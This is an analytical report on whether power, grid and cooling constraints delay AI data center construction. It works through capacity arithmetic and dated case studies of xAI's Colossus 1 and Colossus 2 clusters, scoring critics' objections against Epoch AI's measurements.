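# Power and supply objections to the AI data center build-out: their record and their weight as evidence

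## What a physical-constraint objection says and how it can be scored

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the build-out, estimates that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Forecasts of fast AI progress usually assume that construction will continue at roughly this pace. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a technical supplement to a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. It also projects that company's total power use.

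A physical-constraint objection claims that a planned or forecast build-out will fail or come late because suppliers cannot deliver some material input in time, such as electricity, turbines, grid connections, chips or memory. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents a sober version. It describes electricity as the binding constraint on American computing capacity, meaning that more of any other input would not help. Its evidence includes waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and cloud companies that owned more chips than they could switch on. CSIS still expected a great deal of growth. The newsletter writer Edward Zitron did not, and in autumn 2025 he called gigawatt data centers a pipe dream in *The AI Bubble's Impossible Promises*.

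A forecaster can try to anticipate such objections with a constraint audit, which estimates the power, equipment and materials a forecast requires and compares them with what suppliers can deliver. How far a shortfall should move the forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the audit is to find one if the build-out will be late than if it will not. Forecasters can get a sense of this ratio only from the record of past objections, which is hard to interpret until the claims and units are clear.

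### What a large site needs

Most of the money spent on an AI data center goes into chips. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 of them and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat on to chillers or cooling towers outside the building. The site also needs a great deal of electricity, normally from the public grid, as well as diesel generators for backup, a few thousand construction workers, and permits for building, water and air quality.

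A grid connection is the approval and equipment that let a site draw a stated amount of power. RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection* describes how sites above roughly 20 megawatts (MW) connect to the high-voltage transmission system. The developer and the local utility file a request with the owner of the transmission lines. Engineers then carry out a feasibility study to get a rough cost and schedule, a system impact study to determine what has to be built and who pays, and a facilities study to draw up construction plans. The developer signs an agreement, often with a large deposit, and waits for the utility to build. The process takes several months to several years. It does not settle whether the region has enough power plants to serve the new load, which utilities and power markets deal with separately.

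The slowest part of this lead time, the time from ordering a service or a piece of equipment to having it in use, is often construction. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab study (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), cites the American Transmission Company, which expects 6 to 18 months of studies and then 18 to 60 months of construction wherever a line needs extending, or two to six and a half years in total. The construction time limits what the current reforms can do, because a faster review shortens only the studies. Federal regulators told grid operators in June 2026 to fix their rules for data centers (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). In November PJM, the largest American grid operator, proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in one year-long review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection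 reforms at FERC*).

Developers therefore look for workarounds, most commonly on-site generation, which means producing power at or next to the data center. Stargate is the $500 billion construction program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that the program had seven American sites in April 2026, and that at least three of them were to use on-site gas plants to avoid the wait for a grid connection.

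### IT power and facility power

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, measured in megawatts or gigawatts (GW). Facility power also includes cooling and other loads. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full load. Where better evidence is unavailable, Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

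The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, makes a good worked case. It has eight buildings with 103 MW of IT power each, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*:

IT power = 8 × 103 MW = 824 MW

Facility power = 824 MW × 1.4 = 1,154 MW

Epoch AI's preferred figure for this site, 147 MW of facility power per building, gives a total of 1,176 MW. Either way, the total is about the 1.2 gigawatts people usually quote for Abilene.

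Zitron mistook the 1.2 GW for IT power, multiplied it by 1.43 to allow for cooling, and concluded that the site needed at least 1.7 GW. The multiplier was sound (147 divided by 103 is also 1.43), but the 1.2 GW already included cooling. He compared his 1.7 GW with 550 MW of supply, from a small substation and a set of gas turbines that were not yet finished, which leaves a shortfall of about 1.15 GW. With the correct starting figure, the shortfall is about 0.63 GW. The site did lack power in 2025, but nearly half of the shortfall he reported came from counting cooling twice.

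IT power and facility power are easy to confuse because companies announce both and often do not say which they mean. The developer Vantage lists its Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW. That figure is IT power, which Epoch AI converts to about 2 GW of facility power. The announced figure is only slightly larger than Abilene's 1.2 GW of facility power, but the site is about 70% larger when both are measured by facility power. The term "gigawatt data center" is ambiguous in the same way. Abilene qualifies by facility power but will not qualify by IT power even with all eight buildings running. Epoch AI's own usage has also changed. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) dated the gigawatt milestone by facility power, while *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses IT power.

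Both measures describe capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average use is typically 60 to 80% of it. Power also doesn't translate directly into computing capacity, so an objection can be right about a site's power and still mislead about how much AI computing it can do. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a quarter more IT power than Abilene (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but a fifth less computing capacity (about 818,000 H100-equivalents against 1,019,000), because the two sites use different chips.

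### Four claims that critics run together

"It can't be done" can mean four different things. An impossibility claim is that nobody can build the site at all. A deadline claim is weaker, that nobody can have it running by a stated date. A route claim is that a particular means won't work, for example that the grid cannot serve the site for years. A cost claim is that the site will be much more expensive, even if it is built on time.

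The best-known example is Colossus 1, the Memphis cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built in 122 days after being told it would take two years. The wait for grid power was long, as CSIS notes, so xAI rented mobile gas generators that cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. This refuted the deadline claim but supported the route and cost claims. Someone who had said only that the Memphis grid could not deliver power in time would have been right, but that would have been little help in predicting when the cluster would start.

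Power Magazine observes that, for a developer, a wait of several years for utility service can have the same effect as a refusal. This applies to a single site with only one way to get power. Such waits affect a forecast of total capacity less, because developers can move to another state or bring their own turbines. But these alternatives also take time. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that on-site power often costs much more than grid power, and that permitting for it had already helped delay one gigawatt-scale Oracle site.

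Rough arithmetic suggests that the extra cost usually won't stop anyone from building. Epoch AI puts servers and networking at $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power, out of a total of $38 billion. Written off over five years, that hardware loses about $430 million in value a month. If on-site power costs five cents more per kilowatt-hour than the grid, a gigawatt of IT power costs about $400 million more a year to run, at a PUE of 1.3 and 70% average use. The five years and the five cents are illustrative assumptions, but on these numbers a month of idle hardware costs about as much as a year of the on-site premium. So while builders still have the money, even a correct cost claim is weak evidence for a deadline claim.

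Zitron's essay combines claims about cost, timing and feasibility. It says that the gas turbines are extremely expensive, that Stargate will not have the power it needs before the middle of 2026, and that "more than likely nobody ever will" build a gigawatt data center. The last claim failed within about a year. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put two sites above 1,000 MW of IT power, New Carlisle and xAI's second Memphis cluster, Colossus 2. The claim about mid-2026 did better, at least for Abilene, which had only half of its planned capacity running at that point. But a lack of power may not have been the cause, since contractors were still fitting out four of the site's eight buildings in late July.

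### The scoring rule

An objection counts only if it names a quantity and a date. "Gigawatt data centers are a pipe dream" names no date, so events can refute it but never confirm it. "This site will not have 800 MW of IT power running before January 2027" can be confirmed or refuted by the capacity that outside observers measure on that date. The same measurement gives the slippage, which is the gap between the promised or forecast date and the date the capacity was running. An objection that gets the date right earns credit for the date, but it takes separate evidence to show that the input it named caused the delay.

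Company announcements are not a reliable standard for scoring these objections. Epoch AI found in compiling construction dates that some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when the first computing cluster comes online. At Abilene, the builder, Crusoe, declared the first phase of two buildings "live" on September 30, 2025. A satellite image from four days earlier shows trucks and construction equipment around the second building, and Epoch AI dates its full operation to December 24. A dated statement about capacity already handed over is better evidence than a promise, particularly when it fits other sources. In September 2026, an Oracle executive said that six Abilene buildings with 618 MW had been handed over to the customer, an average of exactly 103 MW per building.

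### How Epoch AI measures a site

Most of the measured capacities come from Epoch AI, which works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The method depends on the fact that a modern AI data center cannot hide its cooling. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment on an image, count the units and fans, and estimate the capacity of each unit from a statistical model built on the specifications of hundreds of products. Then:

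IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead term accounts for the heat that the cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

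Where the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers to multiply it by the server power per chip and by 1.14 for other equipment. Reversing this calculation provides a check on Abilene. Crusoe disclosed 50,000 chips per building, and dividing 103 MW by 50,000 and by 1.14 gives 1.8 kilowatts per chip, or 130 kilowatts for a rack of 72. This is consistent with the "over 100 kilowatts" for such racks.

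Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the modelled capacity. In practice, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of Epoch AI's reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same values, so this range makes the model look more accurate than it is. A further analysis gives a safer figure, that about 80% of IT power estimates should lie within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 824 MW, that means a true value between roughly 590 and 1,150 MW, with a one in five chance of it falling outside that range. If an estimate shows a forecast to be right, or wrong by less than a factor of 1.4, it is therefore weak evidence, unless chip counts or the operator's own figures narrow the range, as they do at Abilene. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin,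 they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building.

Estimates of when a building starts operating are also uncertain. By default, Epoch AI assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if cooling or power is visibly missing. A building that looks finished may still be idle. In mid-April 2026, Epoch AI listed four Abilene buildings as operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, after a post by Oracle, Epoch AI's *Changelog* reduced this to two buildings, with 200 MW of IT power or about 300 MW of facility power, and moved the start date for the other two from April 1 to late May. Images alone therefore can't settle an objection that depends on a difference of a few weeks.

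The last weakness is the database's incomplete coverage, which favors the builders. In early December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%, so it is much better for checking claims about single sites than claims about national totals. It also adds a planned site only after construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely. It therefore omits projects that were abandoned for lack of a grid connection before anyone cleared the land, which are the cases where a critic would have been most clearly right.

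## Colossus 1: 100,000 GPUs in about four months

Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis, Tennessee. On September 2, 2024, Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs) online there. Doubters had quantified their objections that summer, and outside groups counted the generators as xAI installed them, so a forecaster can assess this case more precisely than most.

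### The objections as people made them

The best-known objection is also the worst documented. On its web page *Our gigafactory of compute*, xAI writes, "We were told it would take 24 months to build." xAI does not say who gave the estimate or whether the estimate was for a new building or a converted one. Because the only source is xAI, which gained from beating the estimate, the objection is hard to count as an independent forecast that failed.

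The power requirement is much better documented. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, broke it down by component. An H100 draws 700 watts. The other parts of its server add about 575 watts per GPU, and storage, network switches and other shared equipment add roughly another 10%:

(700 W + 575 W) × 1.10 × 100,000 = 140 MW

They put the total at about 150 MW of IT power. No single data center building then had room for a new installation of that size, and they wrote that xAI was converting an old factory because it had no other options. They still thought the scale was within reach, since they were tracking more than 15 projects by various companies that would have the space for it.

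The sharpest doubts came in July, when Musk said the cluster had started up. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, first posted that the site could not be running for lack of power. It was drawing only about 7 MW from the grid, enough for some 4,000 GPUs, and he did not expect its new 150 MW substation before the last quarter of the year. Then he looked at satellite images and found 14 trailer-mounted gas generators of 2.5 MW each. His revised count of July 23 appears in Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'*. With 8 MW from the grid and 155 MW needed for the full cluster, it comes to:

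Supply = 14 × 2.5 MW + 8 MW = 43 MW

GPUs = 43 ÷ 155 × 100,000 ≈ 28,000

Patel put the number at about 32,000, assuming xAI would limit each chip's power draw. Both figures are a little high because the 155 MW is IT power, while some of the 43 MW had to run the cooling. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the same division gives 20,000 to 23,000.

Another poster quoted by Tom's Hardware used the energy content of gasoline to calculate that the generators would burn 124,000 gallons of fuel a day, and doubted that this was practical without special infrastructure. But the generators ran on natural gas, and the factory stood next to a gas main.

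On July 29 a coalition of Memphis community and environmental organizations raised a different problem in a letter to the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates the city's electricity. The letter, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024), argued that TVA lacked the grid infrastructure and the power to serve xAI while keeping supply reliable for everyone else. It cited an October 2023 notice in which TVA had identified a need for more generation and steadier voltage around Memphis before anyone knew of xAI. TVA had also imposed rolling blackouts during a winter storm in December 2022, when 16 old gas units in Memphis failed to start. The coalition was making a route claim about the grid, and it was concerned more for residents than for xAI's schedule.

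Doubts persisted after the September announcement. Two people with direct knowledge of xAI's chip order and the site's power capacity told The Information they believed fewer than half the chips were running, largely because of constraints on power or networking gear. Late in the year, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked* still treated approval for 150 MW of grid power as the step that would let all 100,000 run at once.

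### The dated record

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives the following estimates.

| Date | Days since work began | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 24, 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 MW |
| August 11, 2024 | 109 | 25,000 | 35 MW |
| September 2, 2024 | 131 | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 299 | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 454 | 276,000 | 340 MW |

The start date is the day a new road appeared in satellite images of the site. Counting back xAI's 122 days from September 2 gives May 3, nine days later. The difference is small, and the satellite date is approximate because Epoch AI gets high-resolution images only sporadically and low-resolution ones about every three days. Neither count includes the earlier negotiations. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center's timeline, *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, local officials had talked with the company behind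 closed doors for months before the public announcement on June 5.

Some other reported durations are less useful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said xAI set up the supercomputer in 19 days, compared with the usual four years, but 19 days can cover only part of the work. xAI also says it doubled the cluster in 92 days, but that figure must leave out some of the time between 100,000 and 200,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's entries for those two milestones are 168 days apart, and xAI's own page gives 276 days from groundbreaking to full scale, which is 62 more than the 122 days for the first build and the 92 for the doubling combined.

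### What remains uncertain about September 2

Epoch AI's entry for September 2 has the same date as Musk's post and is probably not independent of it. The IT power is also about 1.4 kilowatts per chip in each of the first three entries after the start, which suggests that Epoch AI calculated the power from the number of chips. If so, the 139 MW is what 100,000 chips would need, and the figure does not show that the site had that much power.

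*Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Musk as saying the cluster was "online," which could mean that xAI had installed and connected all the chips, or that they were all working at once. According to ServeTheHome's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster that Supermicro Helped Build*, a reporter who toured the site while xAI was already expanding it found four halls running, with 25,000 GPUs each. This evidence is useful but friendly to xAI. Supermicro, which supplied many of the servers, sponsored the video of the tour, and Musk and his team reviewed the footage before publication, as Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports.

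The power supply provides a better check. A week before the announcement, lawyers for several local groups counted the generators again. SELC's *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024), a letter to the county health department dated August 26, lists at least 18 turbines, made up of the 14 small units and four larger ones of 16 MW each. The city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), had meanwhile planned to raise the grid supply to 50 MW by August 1, according to the slides of MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024). If all of this was working at full output, the site had:

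Supply = 14 × 2.5 MW + 4 × 16 MW + 50 MW = 149 MW

After cooling, that leaves 106 to 124 MW for computing, enough for 77,000 to 89,000 chips at Epoch AI's figure of 1.39 kilowatts each. The lower end is more likely, because the site used air-cooled chillers, which tend to need more power than cooling towers. So all 100,000 chips probably could not run at full load on September 2. They might all have run at once if xAI limited each chip's power or added generators in the final week. Three more turbines were on the site on August 26 but not yet operating.

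The same arithmetic also casts some doubt on the claim that a lack of power kept more than half of the chips idle. Fifty thousand chips would have needed about 97 MW including cooling, well below the 149 MW. If fewer than half were running, unfinished networking is a more likely explanation, unless several of the turbines were not running. It seems reasonable to conclude that xAI had 100,000 chips in place by early September and could power most of them, but the date when all of them first ran together is unknown.

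Despite this uncertainty, the 24-month estimate was too long. Even if the cluster counts as complete only once the new substation could supply it, the build took about half the time xAI says it was told to expect. MLGW (2025) confirmed on May 5, 2025, 376 days after work began, that the site was receiving 150 MW from the grid. By February 2025, xAI was already reporting jobs that ran on more than 150,000 GPUs. The best outside support for the site's eventual size came in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's capacity and put it at over 300 MW and 220,000 GPUs.

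### How xAI found the power

xAI started with a building that already had a roof, in an industrial park that already had utilities. A 16-inch gas main and a 20-inch water main served the area, and the substation that had supplied Electrolux was next door. Electricity was the weak point, with only 8 MW available at once.

The quickest improvement was to enlarge the old substation. MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* says that a few more circuit breakers would raise its capacity to 50 MW. xAI paid for the work, which local broadcaster WREG reported cost $760,000. MLGW's engineers found that a 50 MW load would not affect other customers. Dividing its 150 MW request let xAI get the first 50 MW without waiting for the other 100 MW, which required approval from TVA's board, $1.7 million of work on a transmission line, a new substation, and an agreement by xAI to cut its consumption when the grid was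 short of power.

Mobile gas generators, which suppliers could still deliver within weeks, filled most of the gap. They took fuel from a gas line that xAI had built early in the project, according to the *Daily Memphian*'s *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* (2024). xAI ran the generators without air permits, which SELC argued was illegal, and kept adding more. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 turbines, and thermal images later that month showed more than 30 of them operating.

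Here too, the extra cost of on-site power was small compared with the cost of the hardware. Patel and Nishball estimated that electricity for a cluster of this size would cost $124 million a year at ordinary rates, while Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 100,000 GPUs at $5.3 billion. If on-site generation had doubled the electricity bill for the eight months from September 2024 to May 2025, the extra cost would have been about $83 million, or less than 2% of the capital cost.

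Generators alone were not enough, because the site's power draw jumps and drops within milliseconds as the GPUs work on a task together, pause while the system collects their results, and start the next one. ServeTheHome reports that these swings strained the installation enough that the team placed Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of shipping containers, between the power supply and the servers. The batteries absorb the spikes and fill the drops. They produce no energy, so they could not make up for missing megawatts, but they made the available supply more reliable.

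Batteries also helped xAI get its grid connection. TVA's board approved the 150 MW in November 2024. According to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement for Elon Musk's supercomputer* (2024), TVA's chief executive said that xAI had committed to install Megapacks and to show that it could reduce its load on 30 minutes' notice. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* puts the batteries at 150 MW, as much as the grid connection. MLGW had told residents that requests to cut consumption usually last two to four hours and come only a few times a year. This partly answers the coalition's objection, because a grid runs short of generating capacity mainly when demand peaks, and a customer that disconnects then adds little to the problem. However, the protection depends on xAI complying when asked, and a severe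 storm can last longer than four hours.

The new substation came last and was still not in service on January 7, 2025, when MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, spoke to the city council (Mathews, 2025, *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk's lofty*). By May it was delivering 142 MW, and the old substation was supplying the other 8 MW. A further substation, for another 150 MW, was due by December 2025. In Epoch AI's images, it appears finished but unconnected in September 2025, and it is connected by February 11, 2026.

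McGowen raised a physical-constraint objection in January. xAI had just announced plans for a million GPUs, and he warned that the local system might be unable to supply them without new infrastructure, calling this "a physics problem, not a political problem." Six weeks later the site had doubled to 200,000 GPUs. At a PUE of 1.2, that many chips need about 334 MW at full load. The grid connection could supply at most 150 MW, so on-site generation had to cover at least 184 MW. McGowen was right about the utility's system, but its limits did not determine how much computing xAI could install.

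### Skipped and postponed steps

xAI skipped surprisingly little. It did not have to put up a building, which on a new site comes before most of the other work. It also avoided part of the queue for chips, since it took some that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Hetzner. MLGW still carried out its engineering study of the effect on the grid.

Most of the time savings came from doing things in a different order. A developer normally secures the full grid connection before switching on the computers. xAI ran its computers on temporary power while TVA considered the request and contractors built the substation. It applied for an air permit in January 2025, months after the turbines had started, and received one for 15 turbines that July. It also drew on the city's water main at first, leaving until later a planned plant to supply the site with recycled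 wastewater.

The permanent cooling also came later. Between September 2025 and February 2026, xAI replaced its air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. During the changeover, Epoch AI's estimate of the site's IT power fell from 340 MW to 268 MW before recovering in November. The speed of the first build thus led to a later loss of capacity, although by then the cluster had been in use for a year.

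### Why the July count was a poor forecast

The July count was a good measure of what the site could run that day. It implied about 28,000 GPUs, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 25,000 for August 11. It was a poor guide to September because the power supply was growing quickly, from 43 MW on July 23 to about 149 MW on August 26, or roughly 22 MW a week. The same calculation, again using 155 MW, gives 96,000 GPUs for August 26, so a second count five weeks later would have reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

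A careful forecaster could have anticipated some of this in July. MLGW had already announced the increase to 50 MW, and the first 35 MW of generators had arrived within seven weeks of the public announcement, about 5 MW a week. Adding the grid increase and assuming that generators would keep arriving at that rate, the forecaster would have predicted that the site would reach 155 MW in late October. That is almost two months too late, because xAI then brought in four much larger turbines. But it is far closer than the end of the year or 2025, which the forecaster would have predicted by assuming that the site had to wait for the substation.

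Patel wrote that to reach 100,000 GPUs, xAI would need either an early substation or more generators. The substation was late, but xAI got the generators. His figure of 32,000 GPUs was a limit for the rest of the year only if xAI could add neither, and generators took weeks to deliver, compared with about a year for the substation.

The workaround was also fairly small. Eighteen machines supplied about 100 MW, nearly two thirds of it from the four largest. Supplying a full gigawatt with the same equipment would take more than 60 of the 16 MW turbines, or 400 of the trailer units.

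## Colossus 2: a gigawatt claimed in January 2026 and reached by June

In January 2025, Doug McGowen, the head of Memphis's utility MLGW, warned that the local grid might not support xAI's plan for a million GPUs. At the time, the plan had no site or design. xAI had sent the utility no formal details, and McGowen told the city council that neither side was ready for a study. Mathews reported that the expansion could more than triple xAI's power needs, and that MLGW was still reviewing the company's much smaller request for a second 150 MW. McGowen said that power lines can carry only so much before they put other customers' service at risk.

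This claim was about one route to power, the public grid. It gave no date or number of megawatts, so it gets no credit as a forecast of when xAI would expand. But the obstacle was real. Colossus 2, xAI's second cluster, still had no utility power in May 2026, more than a year into construction, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks data center power projects. A year earlier, MLGW had been studying connections of 260 MW to 1.1 GW, but xAI had not submitted a final request.

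### Turbines across the state line

xAI's answer was to make its own power, and to make it in another state. In March 2025 it bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis, with 100 acres next to it, as Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report. In May the Greater Memphis Chamber stated that no turbines would stand in Memphis. This was true. In July xAI acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, six miles from the warehouse, and ran power lines between the two. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* links the move to growing opposition in Memphis to more gas generation there. Mississippi's regulator let xAI run turbines at the plant for up to 12 months without an air permit.

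By August 22 the warehouse had 119 air-cooled chillers, enough for roughly 200 MW of cooling. Ontiveros and colleagues calculated that xAI had done in six months what took 15 months at Stargate Abilene. At this stage power lagged behind cooling. Satellite images from September 8 show several turbines in Southaven that xAI had not fully connected, and they don't look ready until mid-October.

xAI rented most of the early turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which had a fleet of about 600 MW. xAI accounted for 1,140 MW of Solaris's 1,700 MW order book, including some 240 MW for Colossus 1, and Solaris expected to have more than 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. A forecast based on this schedule from the main supplier would have put the gigawatt about a year too late. In mid-May 2026 Cleanview counted 59 turbines at Southaven, with about 1.3 GW of capacity. Nineteen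 of them, with some 500 MW, had arrived since March. At the end of April, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion.

The turbines averaged 22 MW each, nearly nine times the capacity of the trailer units that xAI first brought to Colossus 1. Their size let xAI expand its 2024 workaround to a gigawatt without hundreds of machines.

### The measured timeline

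Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the following dates and capacities.

| Date | Days since land clearing | H100-equivalents | IT power | Facility power (IT power × 1.2 to 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| October 19, 2025 | 233 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 287–335 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 319 | 278,000 | 239 MW | 287–335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 402 | 556,000 | 490 MW | 588–686 MW |
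| June 15, 2026 | 472 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 1,135–1,324 MW |
| February 25, 2027 (projected) | 727 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | 1,837–2,143 MW |

The IT power figures rest mainly on SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The S-1 describes a first cluster of about 110,000 chips and 210 MW, a second of 110,000 chips and 220 MW, and a "next phase of expansion" with at least 220,000 more chips and over 400 MW. Epoch AI takes these megawatts to be the power of the GPU servers alone. Adding its usual 14% for other equipment gives:

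IT power in June 2026 = (210 + 220 + 400) MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

A securities filing is better evidence than a social media post because false statements in it carry legal penalties. It can still describe a plan that slips, so Epoch AI checked the figure against overhead images. It found cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and turbines for about 900 MW. Both are below 946 MW, and the site may not have been able to run every chip at full load. But 850 MW of IT power means 1,020 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, or 1,190 MW at 1.4. Colossus 2 had therefore probably reached a gigawatt of facility power by mid-June, although the margin is small at the lower PUE and cooling estimates can be far off.

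The date is also approximate. In June, Epoch AI still listed this stage as due on July 1, and it has since moved the date two weeks earlier.

Capacity seems to have stayed flat from October to January and then nearly doubled in the ten weeks after April 6. Part of this unevenness comes from the method, since each step in the table is a whole cluster from the filing. The January image shows that a lot of work was under way. xAI had almost finished one array of air-cooled condensers (large fans that release heat into the outside air), and two similar arrays appeared to be under construction. More chillers, batteries and turbines had also arrived.

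Colossus 2 has grown again since June. Epoch AI still put it at 946 MW on November 6, but by the end of the month had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which made it the largest known AI data center on both measures. The projection of 1,531 MW for February 2027 depends on a third building and much more cooling. Even with three more cooling arrays, Epoch AI expects enough cooling for only about 1,390 MW, so xAI would have to bring in mobile coolers for the rest.

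### Three statements about the first gigawatt

By January 18, 2026, Elon Musk had announced on X that Colossus 2 was running as the first gigawatt-scale training cluster. He added that it would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. On January 19, Epoch AI wrote in a post reported by Tom's Hardware that the site was running but probably would not reach 1 GW until May. It estimated the site's cooling capacity at about 350 MW and found that this could not support the planned 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

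The S-1 figures give a sense of the gap. At 2 kilowatts of server power per chip:

IT power for 550,000 chips = 550,000 × 2 kW × 1.14 = 1,254 MW

Cooling of 350 MW is 28% of that, enough for about 154,000 chips. According to a later lawsuit, the turbines xAI had installed by December totaled at least 495 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, 495 MW supports 354 MW of IT power, almost exactly what the cooling could handle. Anyone who counted either the cooling or the turbines in January would therefore have found capacity for roughly a third of what Musk claimed.

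Epoch AI's own earlier forecast had been too optimistic. On November 4, 2025, it predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026. The forecast probably followed xAI's schedule, since the company was then projecting that it would reach a gigawatt 12 months after the start of construction, and land clearing had begun at the end of February 2025.

| Statement | Date given for 1 GW | Facility power at the time given | Error, if the site reached 1 GW on June 15 |
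|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 4, 2025 | February 2026 | about 290–340 MW | about 4 months too early |
| Musk, by January 18, 2026 | already running | about 290–340 MW | about 5 months too early |
| Epoch AI, January 19, 2026 | May 2026 | between 590 and 1,320 MW | about 1 month too early |

These errors may be slightly too large, because the site could have passed a gigawatt at any time after April 6. Epoch AI notes that its milestones can lag behind events. If capacity grew steadily between April 6 and June 15, it passed a gigawatt between May 10 and May 29, depending on the PUE. The January forecast would then have been exactly right, and Musk's claim about four months early. Growth may not have been steady, but even if capacity jumped all at once in mid-June, the January forecast was off by at most about six weeks.

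If Musk meant IT power, his claim was much further off, because Epoch AI's estimate did not pass 1,000 MW until November, ten months later. His prediction of 1.5 GW by April was also wrong. Facility power was below 700 MW at the start of April and reached about 1.5 GW, or somewhat more, by late November. IT power is not expected to reach 1.5 GW before February 2027.

Epoch AI made two of the three forecasts and also supplied the measurements, which is a reason for caution, but SpaceX's own S-1 filing supports its finding that Colossus 2 did not have a gigawatt running in January. The filing covers events as late as May 2026 and still describes the last 400 MW as a future expansion. The two clusters it describes before that total 430 MW of server power, or at most 686 MW of facility power.

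Trade coverage had been even more optimistic. In September 2025 Bisnow, summarizing the SemiAnalysis article by Ontiveros and colleagues, wrote that a gigawatt was possible in three months. That was the most hopeful reading of the contracts, and it was about six months too early. The same article included a delivery schedule from the supplier, Solaris, that pointed to 2027, which was too late.

Epoch AI's January 2026 method worked better because it considered both the equipment already running and the equipment visibly on its way. Dylan Patel's July 2024 figure for Colossus 1 had counted only equipment already in place. By January 2026 the next cooling arrays for Colossus 2 were visible from above, so Epoch could estimate when they would be ready.

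Musk overstated capacity by about a factor of three, but the site caught up within five months. When a site is growing this fast, a large shortfall in megawatts can mean only a short delay. A critic who concluded from the 350 MW of cooling that the gigawatt was years away would have made a bigger mistake than Musk did. Epoch AI also forecast in November 2025 that total computing capacity would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it did.

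### Permits and pollution at both sites

xAI saved time at both sites by running turbines before it had air permits for them. For Memphis, Bisnow contrasts the 35 turbines in aerial photographs from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) with the 15 that xAI had permission to operate. The comparison flatters the company, because the county did not issue the permit for those 15 until July 2025. When the photographs appeared, xAI had no permit for any of the 35. It has since removed most of them. With the second substation apparently finished, Cleanview found 12 turbines left in May 2026, with about 198 MW.

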